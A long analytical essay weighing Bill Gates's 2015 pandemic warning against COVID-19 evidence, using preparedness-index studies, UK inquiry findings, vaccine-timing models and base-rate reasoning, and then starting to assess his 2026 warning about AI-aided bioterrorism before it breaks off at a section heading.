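In October 2019, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Both then had some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

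They fit a wider pattern in the early data. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, measured the correlation between index scores and death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a positive value means the two rise together. At first the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

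Part of the early pattern came from differences in how completely countries counted infections and deaths. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, better-prepared countries recorded more of theirs, which made them look worse. A fair comparison also has to account for age, because rich countries have older populations and COVID-19 mostly killed older people.

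*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) compared 177 countries up to September 2021. It used IHME's estimates, which correct for missing deaths, and examined the share of people infected separately from the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for conditions such as age, income, season and altitude, it tested whether the remaining differences between countries were linked to preparedness scores, hospital capacity or social conditions. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor WHO's evaluations had a meaningful link with infections or with deaths per infection.

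Countries with higher levels of trust tended to have fewer infections. The model implies that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, there would have been 40% fewer infections worldwide (range 24% to 51%). The figure for trust in government is 13%. Both figures assume that trust caused the difference, which the study could not establish. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and more than half of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The Gates Foundation helped fund the research, but the result did little to strengthen the case for the spending Gates had called for.

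A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable result for preparedness with excess deaths from the same institute. For each of 183 countries they worked out how many people would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, and divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

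mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × people in the group)

A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as expected for its age structure. Countries with higher index scores had slightly higher mortality before this adjustment for age (a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance), but lower mortality after it (a correlation of −0.39). With income taken into account, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

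Taken literally, that effect is large. The average person lived in a country that scored 45, and the top score in the 2021 edition was 76. Closing that gap would lower the ratio from the world average of 1.8 to about 0.5. But the United States, which had the top score, ranked only 41st of 57 rich countries for low mortality.

The finding also depends on whose death estimates are chosen. When Ledesma and colleagues used WHO's or The Economist's figures, the link between the overall score and mortality disappeared. They note that those two models rely more on officially reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. That may be right, but for countries with few death records, the link may instead come partly from the national conditions that modellers used to fill the gaps. The researchers also had a stake in the result. NTI had helped produce the index, and its staff led the study with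 staff from Brown University and the Gates Foundation, according to NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by using only countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. It compares deaths in each pandemic year with the earlier trend in 59 such countries. Across all 59, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. On this evidence, the index largely measures how rich and well run a country is. However, the sample includes few of the poor countries where Gates wanted to begin, so it provides little evidence about them.

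The items on Gates's list can also be checked roughly one by one, because Ledesma and colleagues reported results for parts of the index. Capacity in clinics and hospitals had a fairly strong association with lower mortality (−0.41), although income explained much of it. Links between health and security authorities had a weaker association (−0.22), which almost disappeared after the adjustment for income. The associations for practising response plans (−0.12) and being able to deploy medical staff and supplies (−0.11) were weaker still, and either could be due to chance. Government effectiveness, which was not on Gates's list, had a stronger association than any of these (−0.60), and it remained after the adjustment.

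None of this is strong evidence against preparation, because comparisons between countries don't capture the effect of anything that helps every country at once. A vaccine developed by German and American companies also protects people in countries with low scores. If the world had spent ten times as much on vaccine research before 2020, deaths might have fallen everywhere and the correlations might have stayed the same. The studies do undermine the narrower belief that a government could have kept its people safe by building the capacities on a checklist.

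### The British and international inquiries

Britain had a high score but was still unready, its public inquiry found. Heather Hallett, the former judge who leads it, said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with flu. Ministers never properly tested it and abandoned it when COVID-19 came. Britain also had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly, although testing, tracing and isolation are among the first ways to contain a new disease.

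This finding complicates Gates's claim, because the scenario he showed in 2015 was also about flu. A government that based its plan on that scenario might have produced something like the British plan. But Gates had also warned in print about unfamiliar pathogens, and most of the measures he listed would help against any infectious disease.

Gates's proposals for rich countries did not address some of Britain's weaknesses. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, pointed to high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and to health and care services that ran close to capacity even in normal times. After her inquiry had examined more than 18,000 documents, she concluded that better preparation could have avoided "some of" the human and financial cost (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Report and Recommendations In Brief*). That is a more cautious claim than "dramatically less".

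The UK government advised people to keep apart on 16 March 2020 and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. If the order had come a week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, according to modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a separate model and puts the difference at about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. England had recorded some 45,000 deaths by 1 June, so the two estimates are roughly half and three quarters of that toll. One week could matter so much because infections were doubling every three or four days, and stopping their growth two doublings sooner leaves about a quarter as many. Some of the people spared in the spring might still have caught the disease in the second wave, before they could get a vaccine.

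It is less clear that more preparation would have made the order come earlier. According to the inquiry, ministers were slow partly because of a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. More testing would have shown them sooner how far the virus had spread, but they would still have had to act on that information.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at the request of its member states, was harsher, concluding in May 2021 that the world could have prevented the disaster. Its leaders were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen, and counted 16 earlier reports on pandemic preparedness whose recommendations had mostly not been carried out. These findings support Gates's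 claim that the world neglected preparation. However, the panel based its argument on a chronology of missed chances, which cannot show how much harm preparation would have prevented.

### How many lives an earlier vaccine would have saved

The largest estimate of avoidable deaths is for earlier vaccination. In 2021 CEPI set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated what meeting that goal would have achieved in 2020. For each of 180 countries, they used excess deaths to estimate how easily the virus would have spread at each point if no one had been immune. They then used those estimates to simulate the epidemic again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the genome and 232 days earlier than in reality.

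This would have saved 8.33 million more lives by the end of 2021 than the real vaccination campaign did, or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 4.8 million of these additional lives, since many people there died in the 2021 delta wave before doses reached them. High-income countries accounted for only 1.33 million, because the real campaign had already protected most of the people it could there. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the real campaign prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, based on official death counts.

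CEPI funded the 2024 study, in which researchers tested CEPI's own target. They left out China and could not know whether earlier vaccination would have sped up or slowed the arrival of new variants. Still, they stated their assumptions clearly enough for a reader to compare them with what Gates asked for in 2015.

| What the estimate assumes | Whether the 2015 proposals would have supplied it |
|---|---|
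| A working vaccine within 100 days | Partly: Gates asked for more research, but thought that a few months might take a decade to achieve |
| Approval within the same 100 days | Partly: he asked for clearer rules on approving new products |
| Enough doses to repeat the real roll-out 232 days sooner | Not by themselves: none of his seven main recommendations mentions factories |
| Clinics and staff to give the doses | Yes, in poor countries, if governments had paid for stronger health systems |
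| Restrictions that last as long as they really did | No: this was up to governments and the public |

The last assumption makes a large difference. If governments had lifted restrictions soon after reaching their vaccination targets, the number of lives saved would fall by 2.6 million, to 5.76 million, though the average country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions. More factories and stronger health systems would raise the original figure by a similar amount, 2.7 million, to 11.01 million.

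The 100-day timeline is the most demanding assumption. The first vaccination outside a trial came 332 days after the genome was published. Moderna injected its first volunteer on day 65. The large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began on day 198, and the first results came on day 303. Money and research before 2020 could have shortened the early stages, for instance by testing vaccines against related viruses in people. The large trials are harder to speed up, because researchers must wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease. That wait alone took 105 days. In February 2020 Gates described trial results and approval within three months as a future goal, which suggests he did not think one well-funded programme would be enough to achieve it.

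In the model, each day of earlier vaccination saves about 36,000 lives on average (8.33 million divided by 232). If the 2015 proposals, fully funded, had brought vaccination forward by a third of the 232 days, or 77 days, they would have saved about 2.8 million lives, roughly a fifth of the excess deaths in the period. Gaining half of the 232 days would have saved 4.2 million. The number of lives saved per day would vary, because a dose saves the most lives when it is given just before a wave. India began vaccinating in January 2021 and its severe delta wave came that spring, so the last two or three months of delay may have led to more deaths per day than the average.

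Whether Gates's "dramatically less" is accurate depends on what he counts as proper preparation. If it includes a vaccine in 100 days, factories to make it and governments that act early, the phrase is fair, and the models suggest that more than half of the deaths were avoidable. The 2015 list alone could plausibly have saved some millions of lives, but mainly through vaccine research, the item on which the world had already made the most progress by 2020, partly with Gates's own money.

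### The audience that came later

In his 2022 book *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Gates wrote that the official video of his talk had 43 million views, 95% of them after COVID-19 began. Only about 2 million views therefore came in the first five years, when there was still time to prepare. Gates also made the same case to world leaders at the Munich Security Conference in 2017. In May 2020 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he felt terrible, because the whole point of the warning had been to limit the damage, and that he wished he had done more to draw attention to the danger.

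In January 2020 people online began claiming that Gates had known about the virus in advance. They cited a patent held by the Pirbright Institute, a British animal health laboratory that his foundation had funded, but the patent covered a weakened poultry coronavirus. Others claimed that Event 201 had been a rehearsal, and that same month the Johns Hopkins centre explained that its exercise had not been a prediction. In April the *New York Times* reported that opponents of vaccination and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory were using the 2015 talk as evidence that Gates had planned the pandemic to take control of global health. Zignal Labs, a company that tracks online media, counted 1.2 million mentions of conspiracy theories about Gates and the virus between February and April.

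Nothing in the talk supports this claim, but it spread widely. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in May 2020, 28% of American adults said they believed Gates wanted to use vaccination to implant microchips in people. Bollyky and colleagues later found that vaccination rates in middle-income and rich countries were higher where people trusted their governments and one another.

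## How much credit one correct warning earns

Gates's broadest forecasts about pandemics came true, and in his January letter he invites readers to treat that success as a reason to trust his warning on a new subject. Whether they should depends partly on how surprising the success was. Correctly predicting in October that it will rain in Seattle in November shows almost no forecasting skill, because it rains there every November, while correctly predicting snow in Cairo would show much more.

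Statisticians measure the difference with a likelihood ratio. They take two rival descriptions of a forecaster, for instance "has real insight into pandemics" and "knows only how often pandemics have happened before". They work out how probable the outcome was under each description and divide the first probability by the second. The result tells a reader how far to shift an opinion:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

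If the ratio is 1, the event should not change the odds. If it is 10, someone who began at even odds should end at ten to one, or about 91%. Applying this to Gates requires the base rate, which is how often large pandemics happen.

### How often large pandemics happen

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and drugs had changed their course. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population. More intense epidemics were rarer, but in the upper range, doubling the intensity makes an epidemic only about 40% less frequent. The researchers combined this relationship with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 to estimate today's risk.

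Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs about once in 59 years, a chance of 1.7% a year. But they measured COVID-19 by the 3.5 million deaths that countries had reported in the first 72 weeks, and excess deaths were far higher. In 2023, WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, or about 0.9 per 1,000 people a year. Interpolating between the points that Marani and colleagues published suggests that an event of that intensity occurs about once in 110 years.

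A different number from the same research reached the public. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* put the risk at 2% a year and gave someone born in 2000 a 38% chance of having already experienced such a pandemic. The 38% is actually the chance of experiencing a once-in-209-years pandemic during a 100-year life. The researchers arrived at that frequency by assuming that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without restrictions.

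Simulations give higher figures. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, written by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues for a World Bank volume, simulates the coming year 100,000 times, using a model of the world's population and travel to spread flu viruses and coronaviruses. It leaves out bioterrorism and laboratory accidents. It puts the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, and of one that kills at least 10 million people at 4.2%. These figures look inconsistent, because the paper gives COVID-19's toll as 6.5 million reported deaths, and a smaller event should be more frequent. On the paper's own curve, however, 2–3% a year corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, which is much closer to estimates of COVID-19's excess deaths than to the reported count.

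The disease-modelling company Metabiota had earlier estimated the chance at 2.5–3.3% a year, as the Center for Global Development reported, and at 22–28% over ten years, according to Devex. These estimates are hardly independent support, since Madhav and Oppenheim had both worked at Metabiota. The forecasting company Airfinity put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by 2033 at 27.5%, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023).

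If the yearly chance of an event, p, stays the same, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 2%, the chance is about 10% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% over twenty (1 − 0.98²⁰).

| Estimate | Event | Per year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, reported deaths | As intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 8% | 29% |
| The same curve, excess deaths | As intense as COVID-19 | 0.9% | 4% | 17% |
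| Round figure | As deadly as COVID-19 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Madhav and colleagues | As deadly as COVID-19 | 2–3% | 10–14% | 33–46% |
| Airfinity | As deadly as COVID-19 | 3.2% | 15% | 47% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 4.2% | 19% | 58% |

Researchers published all of these after COVID-19 began, but someone in 2015 could have worked out a similar figure. Three flu pandemics in the previous hundred years, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, had each killed about a million people or more, which suggests about a 3% chance a year. In September 2019, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* used 4% a year for a flu pandemic of any severity.

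### What the hit is worth

Suppose a well-informed forecaster in 2015 would have put the chance of a severe pandemic within 20 years at 60%, and someone who knew only the base rate would have put it at 33%. The pandemic came, so the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 33, or about 1.8. A reader who had thought Gates equally likely to be either kind of forecaster should now put the chance that he was well informed at about 64%.

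These inputs are illustrative, though 60% is close to what a generous reading of Gates's Vox interview implies. Other reasonable inputs change the answer:

| Well-informed forecaster | Base-rate forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 43% (the less generous reading of the interview) | 33% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 17% (0.9% a year) | 3.5 |
| 60% | 58% (4.2% a year) | 1.0 |

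The last row matters because Gates chose 10 million deaths as the threshold in his talk. If an event of that size has a yearly chance of 4.2%, a person with no insight would have called it more likely than not, and Gates earns no credit for being right. Even with a base rate of 33%, a forecaster who had been certain of a pandemic could gain only 3 to 1.

Gates earns slightly more credit because the pandemic came early. At a constant yearly risk, a 60% chance over 20 years means about 20% in the first five, against 10% for the base rate, so the ratio rises to 2.1. If no severe pandemic had come by 2035, the evidence would have counted against the forecast by 67 to 40, or 1.7 to 1. The two outcomes were therefore about equally informative, and neither could have proved much.

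Gates later put a number on the risk, telling the *Wall Street Journal* in January 2025 that the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years was between 10% and 15%. That comes to 2.6–4.0% a year, in the middle of the published estimates, so by then, at least, he seems to have been using the same base rate as others.

Trusting Gates about pandemics also doesn't justify trusting him as much about AI. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a good judge of pandemics has a 60% chance of being a good judge of AI-aided bioterrorism, and a poor judge of pandemics has a 40% chance. A reader who began by giving Gates a 50% chance of being a good judge of each would raise that to 64% for pandemics after COVID-19, but only to 53% for AI-aided bioterrorism.

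### The people who had already said it

Gates was repeating a warning that specialists had given for at least a decade. In May 2005 the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published Gates's article ten years later, that in a flu pandemic the world would be badly short of vaccine factories and medical supplies. He also wrote that a pandemic could bring the global economy to a standstill, according to *Osterholm says world isn't ready for flu pandemic* (2005) by CIDRAP News, from the research centre he directs. He ended another essay that year by imagining a commission that would ask how well leaders had prepared "when they had clear warning", a line he quoted in *Coronavirus* (May 2020).

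Many others warned of a pandemic in 2005. That May, *Nature* published ten articles on the threat in one issue, and *Foreign Affairs* followed with a special section (CIDRAP News, 2005). In that section, the science journalist Garrett (2005) wrote in *The Next Pandemic?* that scientists had "long forecast" a flu capable of infecting 40% of humanity. That November, *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Gibbs and Soares, 2005), published in *Scientific American*, called the next pandemic "inevitable" and asked whether the world was ready.

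Similar warnings continued up to the eve of COVID-19:

- In February 2006 Larry Brilliant, a doctor who had helped eradicate smallpox, spoke at the same TED conference that Gates would address nine years later. He said that 90% of the epidemiologists in a survey expected a large pandemic in the lifetime of their children or grandchildren. It might kill 165 million people and cost the world economy up to $3 trillion.
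- In November 2008 the US National Intelligence Council, in its report *Global Trends 2025*, described a new and highly transmissible respiratory disease that might emerge by 2025. It named China as a likely place of origin and coronaviruses like SARS among the possible causes.
- In January 2019 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that the country and the world would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak.
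- In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by WHO and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. One of its members was a senior executive of the Gates Foundation.

The 2008 report was better than the talk by most standards, since it gave a date, a region and the right family of viruses. On the morning of the talk, Intellectual Ventures, the company of Gates's former colleague Nathan Myhrvold, published *Ebola's Grim Reminder* (2015), which also warned that the next epidemic might kill millions and pointed readers to Gates's articles.

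If most epidemiologists would have given a pandemic about the same probability as Gates did, its arrival is equally good evidence of all their judgement. His correct warning may therefore show little special foresight, but it may also show that he passed on expert opinion accurately. Politicians and executives rarely read *Nature*, so a famous layman who picks the right specialists and reports their views without much distortion is useful.

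Gates's own words favour the second reading. *A new kind of terrorism could wipe out 30 million people*, the text of his 2017 speech to the Munich Security Conference, attributes his central forecast to what "epidemiologists say". This reading limits how much weight the new warning can carry. Someone who relays experts well gives people a reason to consult them. Once they have, his agreement adds almost nothing, and if the experts disagree with one another, he can only have sided with some of them.

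### Why people remember the warnings that came true

Public figures warn of many disasters, most of which do not happen. If 50 of them each warned of a different disaster with a 5% chance of striking within ten years, and none had any insight, the chance that at least one would turn out right is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Journalists would then look up that person's old speeches and overlook those of the people who were wrong. Gates's talk fits this pattern well, since nearly all its viewers watched it after the pandemic began.

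The warnings of 2005 show how the same experts look when the pandemic they warn of doesn't arrive. Most of those warnings concerned H5N1, a bird flu. That September, David Nabarro, the United Nations official coordinating the response, said a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. President George W. Bush asked for broader powers to use the military in an outbreak, and the head of the US aid agency made bird flu its top priority. But H5N1 did not spread easily between people, and it had killed fewer than 500 by 2020. The 2009 pandemic was a different flu and much milder than the warnings had suggested. In the meantime, Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*, a profile of Osterholm, noted that some scientists and journalists were sceptical. The same essays that might have made him seem an alarmist in 2010 made him seem a prophet by the summer of 2020.

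After an event, people also tend to overestimate how likely they had thought it was. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When asked later to recall their estimates, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes they believed had happened. A reader who now feels that it was obvious in 2015 that a pandemic was coming may be making the same mistake. This bias can give Gates too much credit by making "significant chance" sound like a firm prediction, or too little by making the prediction seem easy.

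A single forecaster who makes several versions of one forecast can also benefit from selection. Gates gave the period as the next few decades in the talk, 20 years in the journal and his lifetime in the Vox interview. He gave it as 30 years in remarks quoted in Business Insider's *Bill Gates just made an alarming point*, and as 10 to 15 years in Munich. His thresholds ranged from "far worse than Ebola" to 30 million deaths. The versions are broadly consistent and the variation isn't dishonest, but anyone who quotes only the version that best fits what happened will overrate him.

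### Gates's other forecasts

Sampling the rest of Gates's record without first checking how each forecast turned out corrects for selection bias. He has made hundreds of predictions in 50 years of public life, and the following eight are a small sample, weighted towards health and technology.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Spam email solved within two years | Most email was still spam in 2006 | Miss |
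| January 2015 | Share of children who die before age five halves by 2030 | Deaths rose in 2025 | Open, well behind |
| February 2017 | "Reasonable probability" of an outbreak killing over 30 million in under a year, within 10–15 years | None so far | Open |
| February 2017 | Last case of polio that year, if conflict zones stayed stable | Wild polio was still spreading in 2025 | Miss |
| August 2020 | COVID-19 largely over in rich countries by the end of 2021 and worldwide by the end of 2022 | Omicron wave in early 2022; WHO ended the emergency in May 2023 | Miss for rich countries, close for the world |
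| December 2020 | More than 200,000 further American deaths in the coming months | About 250,000 by April 2021 | Hit |
| July 2023 | The risks of AI are manageable | Gates now says nobody is managing them | Cannot be scored |
| October 2023 | GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | AI improved far faster than he expected | Miss |

The Munich forecast has not strictly come true, though people often count it as another hit. Gates warned of 30 million deaths within a year, and COVID-19 killed about 10 million people in its worst year. The period he gave runs until somewhere between 2027 and 2032. He called the probability "reasonable", which is as vague as "significant" and could cover very different numbers. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic with at least 35 million deaths at 2% a year, or 26% over 15 years. Thirty million deaths within a year is about 4 deaths per 1,000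 people. On the curve from Marani and colleagues, a pandemic that intense happens about once in 300 years, which gives a chance of only about 5% over 15 years.

The spam forecast is the clearest failure. Gates made it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, speaking about his own industry while his own company was working on the problem. Filters later hid most spam from most users, which partly solved the problem, but the senders never stopped. Gates was similarly overoptimistic about polio. His foundation had spent billions of dollars on eradication, and in 2018, a year after the supposed last case, he said the world was on the verge of achieving it. *Our Big Bet for the Future* (Gates and Gates, 2015), the annual letter he wrote with his then wife Melinda two months before the TED talk, was equally hopeful. Devpolicy's *Gates' annual letter makes big bet on a bright future* (2015) called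 it "a gust of optimism" and listed the breakthroughs it promised, including that more diseases would disappear and Africa would be able to feed itself.

Most of Gates's misses come from expecting effort and money to solve problems sooner than they do, especially problems he is working on himself. An exception is his 2015 estimate for vaccine development, which overestimated the time needed. His December 2020 forecast was a projection by IHME that he was quoting, and it was good. His record is better when he relays a model's projection than when he predicts the success of a campaign.

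A warning is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from someone who is usually optimistic. Someone who warns of disaster every year would have warned in 2026 whether or not the danger was real, whereas an optimist has probably seen a reason to worry. Gates's warning is therefore stronger evidence about AI, which he was enthusiastic about for years, than about biological threats, which he has warned about steadily since 2015.

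His forecasts about AI bear most directly on the new warning, and they are poor. In his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, Gates did not expect AI to change work as dramatically as the Industrial Revolution had. He opposed a pause in development because neither criminals nor "people who want to use AI to design nuclear weapons and bioterror attacks" would stop. The essay contains nothing else about AI-enabled bioterrorism, which he ranked as a greater danger than a natural pandemic two and a half years later. By August 2026 he was writing that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on AI transition* (2026).

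The earlier essay did not give Gates's full view at the time. Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out that a few weeks before, he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calling the risks "manageable" also does not contradict the 2026 warning, because people can fail to manage a manageable risk. The October 2023 remark to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* is harder to excuse. Gates said he thought the technology behind ChatGPT had reached a plateau, though he allowed that he might be wrong. In an August 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations.

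Gates has underestimated AI before. His record doesn't show whether he is still underestimating it and the danger is worse than he thinks, or whether he judges the technology badly and has now overcorrected.

### Expertise, interests and reputation

Gates (2026), in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, wrote that his only two jobs had been building software at Microsoft and, full-time since 2008, giving away the money he made there. Few people have spent so long on both computing and infectious disease, the two fields that AI-aided bioterrorism combines. But he has practised only computing. His knowledge of disease comes from reading, travel and conversations with the scientists he funds, and his career has not involved laboratory work or the study of terrorist groups.

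Advances in software alarmed Gates in 2026. In the August interview he named three occasions when a technical advance had stunned him: the graphical user interface in 1980, an early demonstration of what became ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in 2026. He said he knew coding better than any other subject and that these tools were now in a meaningful sense better at it than he was. He speaks from expertise about programming, but extending his conclusion to pathogens requires assuming that progress in one field carries over to the other. He has no more authority on that question than any other careful reader of the evidence.

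Gates's warnings about AI go against his financial interests in some respects but not in others. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still owned a stake in the company in 2023, according to Henshall. Fortune (2023) reported that he had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and that Microsoft had put $13 billion into it. His calls for a tax on AI use and compulsory reviews of dangerous systems therefore go against his own interests, and courts and historians generally give such testimony extra weight. But his January letter singled out open source AI. OpenAI and Microsoft earn money from models that they run on their own computers, and rules against open-weight models would weaken some of their cheapest competitors. There is no evidence that this influenced Gates, and people with no such interest share his concern, but this part of his warning should not get the same extra weight.

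In the same interview, Gates conceded that he might be a flawed messenger. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he cited his vast wealth and his past as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive. A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he ran it. He has also faced a long scandal over his meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He withdrew from an AI conference in February 2026, after the release of Epstein's emails, and testified to a House committee for six hours in June. When Axios asked whether the scandal reduced his credibility, he called the association "a huge mistake" and said that earlier troubles, such as the antitrust trial and his divorce, had also drawn attention away from his causes.

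These matters affect some of his claims more than others. Anyone can examine the experiments that test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, and his private conduct has no bearing on their results. His conduct matters more when he asks to be taken at his word. In August he said that technology executives who understood AI were "very worried" in private but kept quiet to protect their fundraising. Nobody outside those conversations can check that, so whether readers believe it depends partly on their view of his honesty and judgement. The January warning contains no claims that readers have to take on his word.

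### How researchers judge warnings and forecasters

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, proposed a method for judging warnings in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied people who foresaw disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud but were ignored by those in charge. From these cases they listed traits under four headings: the warning, the person who gives it, the people who must decide, and the critics. An analyst rates each trait as high, medium, low or absent. A high total means the warning deserves serious investigation.

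Gates only partly meets Clarke and Eddy's criteria for the person giving a warning. They look for proven technical expertise, which he has in computing but not in biology, and for reasoning from data. The 2015 articles meet the second test, but the January letter contains no data. Their other criteria favor him more. Nothing like the attack he describes has happened before, and Clarke and Eddy found that decision-makers tend to dismiss dangers without precedent. Responsibility is spread over many agencies and companies, which is another of their warning signs. Some critics of restrictions on AI also have money at stake.

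A serious weakness of the method is that Clarke and Eddy built it from warnings that had come true, so it cannot show how many false warnings would have scored just as high. People easily neglect a danger that has no precedent, but most imaginary dangers have no precedent either. Clarke and Eddy also applied the method to warnings that were still unresolved in 2017, choosing Laurie Garrett, the journalist who had written about bird flu in 2005, for pandemics and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for AI. Gates is an odd fit for the method in any case, because he is famous and their typical prophet is an obscure specialist whom nobody important will meet.

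The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided that weakness by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Specialists were barely more accurate than well-read people from other fields, and the experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest. His later forecasting tournaments found a small group of people who did consistently well. They gave numerical probabilities, started from base rates and revised their estimates often, in small steps.

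The January warning is weak by these standards because it gives no probability or base rate and comes from one of the most famous people alive. Gates does better on willingness to revise. He moved from "manageable" in 2023 to alarm in 2026 and attributed the change to the unexpected pace of progress, though he moved in one large step. Tetlock's tournaments mostly asked about events within a year or so, and in his earlier research accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead. If hardly anyone can forecast rare events a decade away, Gates's lack of a proven record doesn't count against him in particular, but his one success with a pandemic is still no substitute for evidence about AI.

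## What the evidence says about AI and biological weapons

Gates's January sentence combines four claims: the attacker would be a non-government group, it would use open-weight tools, the tools would help it design an agent, and the result would be a usable weapon. Researchers have studied some of these much more closely than others.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that bears on it | State of that evidence |
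|---|---|---|
| A non-government group | Records of who misuses AI; trials with untrained people | One developer's detailed report on its own users; a few trials, mostly with novices |
| Open-weight tools | Comparisons of open and closed models | Good on general ability, thin on biology |
| Design of an agent | Tests of biological knowledge; results from design software | Plentiful, but mostly about known agents |
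| A usable weapon | Laboratory trials; the history of weapons programmes | One large trial, covering part of the process |

The relevant measure for each part is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI tool than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that only repeats textbook material gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### Chat models and biological design tools

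Two kinds of software come up in this debate. General chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about almost any subject in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from genetic sequences or protein structures and produce new ones, which mean little to someone without training.

AI design tools have advanced quickly. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tried about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, wrote in August 2026 that such research was moving faster than its regulation. But the Stanford and Arc team started from a well-studied, harmless virus and could test hundreds of designs cheaply on bacteria, which nobody can do with designs for a human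 disease.

Gates's word "design" fits these tools best, but most of the published evidence is about whether chat models could help someone reproduce an agent that already exists. Harvard's Belfer Center treats AI models, biological data and manufacturing as layers that together can turn a digital design into something physical. It considers the most immediate risk to be that chat models and open biological tools lower the barriers for inexperienced people.

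### Tests against expert virologists

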